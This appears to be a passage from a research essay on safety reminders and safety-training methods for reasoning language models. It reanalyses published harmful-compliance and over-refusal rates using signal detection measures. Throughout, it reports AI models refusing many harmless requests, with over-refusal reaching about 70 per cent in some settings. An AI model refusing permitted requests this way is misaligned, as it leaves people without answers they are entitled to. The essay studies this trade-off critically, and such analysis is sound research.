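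*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the damage comes from rewriting the context rather than shortening it. Part of its evidence is that agents solved as many programming tasks when software replaced old tool results with placeholders as when it summarised them. But that result is about solved tasks, so it doesn't show that the agents also followed their rules.

These remedies restate a rule when the context changes. Another option is to restate it just before a consequential action, as surgical teams pause for a final check before an incision. When such actions are rare, this causes far fewer false alarms than checking every step. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, 4 of which are hard to undo, and each check has an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm. Checking every step would interrupt 98 per cent of harmless tasks at least once, while checking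 only those 4 would interrupt 8 per cent.

Checking only before consequential actions can miss harm that an agent does through a series of steps that each look minor. The check also has to include the user's original rule. In the inbox experiment, a check just before each deletion could easily have passed if it had used only a summary that described the task as deleting unwanted emails. None of these experiments compared raising safety before consequential actions with raising it at regular intervals, so the advantage of the first is still inferred rather than measured.

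## Which placement improves decisions and which only adds refusals

Developers usually test a safety reminder on their own choice of models and requests, which makes placements hard to compare. Ri and colleagues tested three reminders on the same four open models, with the same requests and graders. SafePath puts a sentence at the start of the trace, Progressive Self-Reflection checks the trace at fixed intervals, and SafeRemind interrupts it when the model's next-word prediction becomes more certain. The table gives harmful compliance and then over-refusal, in per cent.

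| Model | No reminder | Start (SafePath) | Periodic (Progressive Self-Reflection) | Triggered (SafeRemind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 |

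Whenever a reminder reduced a model's harmful compliance, it also increased that model's over-refusal. Ri and colleagues conclude that reminders mostly push models towards refusal and don't make them deliberate.

The columns differ in the wording of the reminders as well as their placement, and the team adapted two of the methods. Progressive Self-Reflection was designed for the answers of chat models, but here it ran only inside the trace, every 32 tokens and at most four times. If every check counted towards that limit, all four came within the first 128 tokens, which is closer to an early check than a repeated one. The team's version of SafeRemind responded to a sudden drop in entropy rather than to low entropy at the end of a paragraph, and could insert up to three reminders. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of reminder. In Phi-4-Reasoning, all three reminders produced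 almost the same result.

### Better judgment or a lower threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, distinguishes two reasons refusals might rise. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. A reminder could move the groups further apart, which would improve the model's judgment. Or it could lower the threshold, so that the model refuses more of both.

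Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply the theory to refusal with two measures:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

c = −½ × [z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of harmless requests refused)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold, c, is lower when the model refuses more readily. A model that refuses 84 per cent of harmful requests and 16 per cent of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If it refused 98 per cent of harmful requests and 50 per cent of harmless ones, d′ would still be about 2, but c would be about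 −1.

A refusal threshold can move for reasons unrelated to harm. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same two measures to study the effect of adding a blank image to a request.

Ri and colleagues did not calculate d′. The values below are a new calculation from their published rates.

| Model | No reminder | Start | Periodic | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
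| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.36 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The start reminder raised sensitivity in Olmo and Qwen3, barely changed it in GPT-OSS and eliminated it in Phi. With 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests, the standard error of each change is about 0.05 or 0.06. The gains in Olmo and Qwen3 are therefore too large to be due to chance, but the 0.03 change in GPT-OSS could easily be.

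The conclusion that reminders mainly increase refusals looks right, but in Olmo and Qwen3 the extra refusals fell on harmful requests more often than a lower threshold alone would explain. The start reminder reduced Olmo's harmful compliance to 30.7 per cent and raised its over-refusal to 49 per cent. Lowering the threshold alone by enough to reach the same harmful compliance would have raised over-refusal to about 60 per cent. For Qwen3, over-refusal rose to 13.5 per cent, compared with the 18 per cent expected from a lower threshold alone. The threshold still moved more than the sensitivity did. In Olmo, the threshold (c) fell by 0.91 while the sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.27.

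Even this modest gain could be an artefact of the formula, which assumes that suspicion varies equally within the two groups. If it varied 25 to 30 per cent less among harmful requests, lowering the threshold would produce the results for Olmo and Qwen3 without any improvement in judgment. Researchers could test this by making the model more or less ready to refuse, without using a reminder, and plotting the two rates at each setting. They could then check whether the results with the reminder are better than that curve.

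Phi's result is stranger, because with the start reminder it refused 71.9 per cent of harmless requests and only 68.1 per cent of harmful ones. The choice of requests may explain this, since most of the harmful ones were disguised to look innocent and many of the harmless ones were included because they look dangerous. If a reminder makes a model react more strongly to alarming words, it will refuse harmless requests that look dangerous more often than harmful ones that look innocent.

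These results don't identify a best placement. The start reminder did clearly better than the triggered one in Qwen3, but the difference in Olmo could be due to chance. The gain from the start reminder also doesn't appear consistently elsewhere. Yang and colleagues published results for disguised harmful requests and XSTest's harmless ones. Applying the same formula to those results shows that SafePath's inserted sentence lowered d′ from 1.61 to 1.29 in the distilled Llama model and from 1.05 to 0.67 in the distilled Qwen model, but raised it from 2.40 to 2.46 in Qwen3-8B. XSTest has only 250 harmless requests, so these changes are much less certain than the ones in the table.

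### Fewer changes of stance

Ri and colleagues also argue that reminders suppress the little deliberation there is. With each reminder in place, they again counted how many times a trace switched stance and how many of those switches significantly affected the answer. Across the three reminders and four models, 22 of the 24 counts went down.

| Model | Switches that affected the answer, per trace: no reminder | Start reminder |
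|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.05 |

But fewer switches don't necessarily mean worse decisions. Olmo lost about 85 per cent of its effective switches while its d′ doubled. If a reminder leads the model to the right decision in the first sentence, no later correction is needed. Phi also lost most of its effective switches, but its d′ fell below zero. The count measures how often the text changed the outcome, not whether it improved it. Since every request in the test is labelled harmful or harmless, researchers could count switches towards the correct decision separately from switches away from it.

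### Training methods

The team also trained the four models with six published methods:

- STAR-1 trains on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning from outside the model.
- SafeKey adds training on the key sentence at which a trace turns towards a safe answer.
- R1-ACT adds an explicit assessment of harm to the trace.
- ThinkSafe tells the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, keeps the safe responses it writes, and trains it to give them without being told.
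- STAIR trains the model to prefer the better of two responses, using a search through possible lines of reasoning.
- RAPO rewards a model for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk.

The table gives harmful compliance and over-refusal in per cent for three of the models, with d′ in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 (0.43) | 47.3 / 38.5 (0.36) | 26.5 / 44.9 (0.76) |
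| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 (0.34) | 35.8 / 45.3 (0.48) | 71.7 / 14.8 (0.47) |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 (0.42) | 52.7 / 33.5 (0.36) | 71.0 / 19.4 (0.31) |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 (0.13) | 53.5 / 39.2 (0.19) | 54.6 / 46.7 (−0.03) |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 (0.63) | 40.8 / 40.8 (0.47) | 18.8 / 52.3 (0.83) |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 (0.78) | 55.4 / 53.4 (−0.22) | 44.0 / 67.5 (−0.30) |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 (0.02) | 47.5 / 38.8 (0.35) | 26.4 / 68.6 (0.15) |

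Again, no method improved both rates in any model. Training changed the rates much more than reminders did in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, and it did not always increase refusals. STAR-1 and SafeKey raised GPT-OSS's compliance with harmful requests from 26.5 to about 71 per cent, perhaps because the borrowed traces displaced OpenAI's safety training.

ThinkSafe is the only method that raised d′ in all three models, although the rise in GPT-OSS could be chance. RAPO had the best result in Qwen3 and also did well in Olmo, where harmful compliance fell from 70.6 to 17.7 per cent and over-refusal rose from 21.2 to 49.9 per cent, taking d′ from 0.26 to 0.93. But it pushed d′ below zero in Phi and GPT-OSS, the two models for which Ri and colleagues had to adapt it to a different trace format. They argue that the adaptation kept the method's intent, but I would not count these two results heavily against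 RAPO.

Training on a model's own traces, as ThinkSafe and STAIR do, reduced the number of switches that affected the answer, while training on outside traces, as STAR-1 and SafeKey do, largely preserved it. But ThinkSafe improved sensitivity most consistently, and SafeKey improved it in none of the three models. This is another reason not to treat the number of effective switches as a measure of good judgment.

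How much a method increases over-refusal also depends heavily on which harmless requests researchers test it with. *ThinkSafe* reports that its method reduced harmful compliance on disguised requests from 51.1 to 29.2 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B, while over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 1.2 to 2.0 per cent. When Ri and colleagues tested the method on the larger Qwen3-8B, over-refusal rose from 6.0 to 44.6 per cent. They also used different training settings, but their harder harmless requests probably explain much of the gap.

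Some methods greatly increase over-refusal even on XSTest. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that over-refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 1.6 to 41.2 per cent after SafePath's training and to 36.4 per cent after STAR-1's. Yang and colleagues measured similar rises in the same model, so more than one team has now found a large increase after SafePath's training. With either method, the model refused every harmful request that was stated outright, but it refused less reliably when it had to piece together a harmful aim from fragments of a long text.

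Reasoning-to-Defend teaches a model to label each step of its reasoning. In its developers' tests on XSTest, this did not seem to make the model refuse more harmless requests. But *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, the paper on PreSafe, reports that the method often substantially increased refusals of ordinary harmless requests.

### When extra refusals are worth it

Whether a reminder is worth using depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, a reminder pays when:

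cost of one harmful compliance / cost of one wrongful refusal > (1 − h)/h × (rise in over-refusal / fall in harmful compliance)

In Olmo, the start reminder cut harmful compliance by 39.9 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 27.9 points. If 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, the reminder prevents 399 harmful responses and causes 27,621 wrongful refusals. It is therefore worth using only if one harmful response is worse than about 69 wrongful refusals. With the same share of harmful requests, this threshold is about 40 for Qwen3, 97 for GPT-OSS and 215 for Phi.

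These figures are very sensitive to h. For Olmo, the ratio falls to about 6 if one request in ten is harmful and rises to about 700 if one in a thousand is. The harms prevented also vary in severity. Leaving 69 people without an answer about cleaning products may be justified to prevent a poisoning, but not to prevent a rude joke. A developer could reasonably use the reminder in a tool for chemists and leave it out of a general chatbot.

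The calculation is also a poor guide to ordinary use because Ri and colleagues deliberately chose hard test requests. They left out several standard sets of harmful requests because the models already refused nearly all of them, and they took their harmless requests from collections built to provoke mistaken refusals. If only one harmless request in twenty were that difficult, and the reminder had no effect on the others, Olmo's ratio would drop from 69 to about 3.5.

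The benefit of a reminder could shrink too. Without one, Olmo complied with only 3.4 per cent of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench, so a reminder has little left to prevent. On AdvBench and XSTest together, the four models have d′ values between 3.0 and 3.6, compared with 0.26 to 0.76 on the hard requests. GPT-OSS has the highest d′ on the hard requests but only the third highest on the easy ones. Comparisons of d′ are therefore informative only within the same set of requests.

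### Larger models

Ri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only open models of moderate size. The closest evidence on frontier models concerns instructions in the system prompt, the developer's text that comes before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 72 such prompts on 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was more likely to refuse when the prompt stressed refusing unsafe requests (average c of 0.30) than when it stressed answering directly (0.55). Making the instructions more explicit and adding a rule for uncertain cases lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but raised d′ only from 2.36 to 2.41.

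This supports the view that safety instructions mostly change how readily a model refuses. It is limited evidence about the frontier models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt because of expense. It is also not direct evidence about a reminder inside the trace, which can draw on the request and the reasoning so far.

Larger models may judge better without being any less inclined to refuse. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studied a related question, whether a model recognises when it should act, in 44 open models. Sensitivity rose with size within each family of models, but size did not determine the threshold for acting. Changing the models' activations moved the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity. If the same is true of refusal, developers could keep a reminder's gain in sensitivity while undoing some of its extra refusals. In Olmo, returning over-refusal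 to its original 21.2 per cent would leave harmful compliance at about 61 per cent with the start reminder, a real but small improvement on the 71 per cent without it.

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) tests whether reasoning helps in larger models, though most of them are now old. It compares five reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, and scores each by its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Only DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its counterpart, by 0.71 to 0.54. Qwen3-235B scored 0.43 with reasoning and 0.65 without. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96 per cent of harmful requests, but also 49 per cent of harmless ones. Reasoning can therefore fail to improve safety decisions in larger models as well as small ones.

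The same paper sorts traces by how they treat the decision. Traces that weighed both sides led to the right outcome for 81 per cent of harmful requests and 81 per cent of harmless ones. Traces that assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious were right for 61 and 97 per cent. The paper calls the second pattern a red flag because of the harmful requests it lets through. But those traces separate harmful from harmless requests better, with a d′ of 2.16 compared with 1.76. They let more harmful requests through because the model is less ready to refuse. The two kinds of trace also came from different mixes of requests, so these figures don't show how weighing both sides would affect the outcome for a given request.

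### Exceptions and missing outcomes

Training a model to recover from a bad line of reasoning can improve the trade-off. Peng and colleagues' RECAP, which Ri and colleagues did not test, made a distilled Llama model much safer without lowering its score on harmless requests. Kim and Kumar (2026) take the idea further in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* with SEAR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On harmful requests, they reward the trace for exploring a harmful response, up to a limit, and reward the answer for being safe. They want the model to work out what a request could lead to before it decides.

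SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless requests, compared with 0.892 for a model trained with a reward for the answer alone. The measure is a quadratic mean, √[(safety² + compliance²)/2], so a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. But Kim and Kumar report that SEAR had the lowest over-refusal of the models they compared, so extra refusals don't explain its score. However, SEAR's traces contain harmful text by design, which makes them unsafe to show to users.

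In both methods, the model makes the decisive safety judgment only after it has started towards a harmful response. Their success shows that a model can become safer without an early push towards refusal, though it doesn't show that a late reminder would work in a model that hasn't been trained this way.

Counting only refusals and compliance also hides some of the better responses. A model unsure about the cleaning question could ask what the user wants to know, or list the dangerous pairs without explaining how to produce the gas. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts asking for safe help raised the share of responses offering a safe alternative from 2.8 to 6.8 per cent, and prompts asking for clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32 to 47 per cent. Refusal and compliance rates could fail to reflect much of the improvement if a reminder turned a refusal into a useful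 warning, or a harmful answer into a question about the user's purpose.
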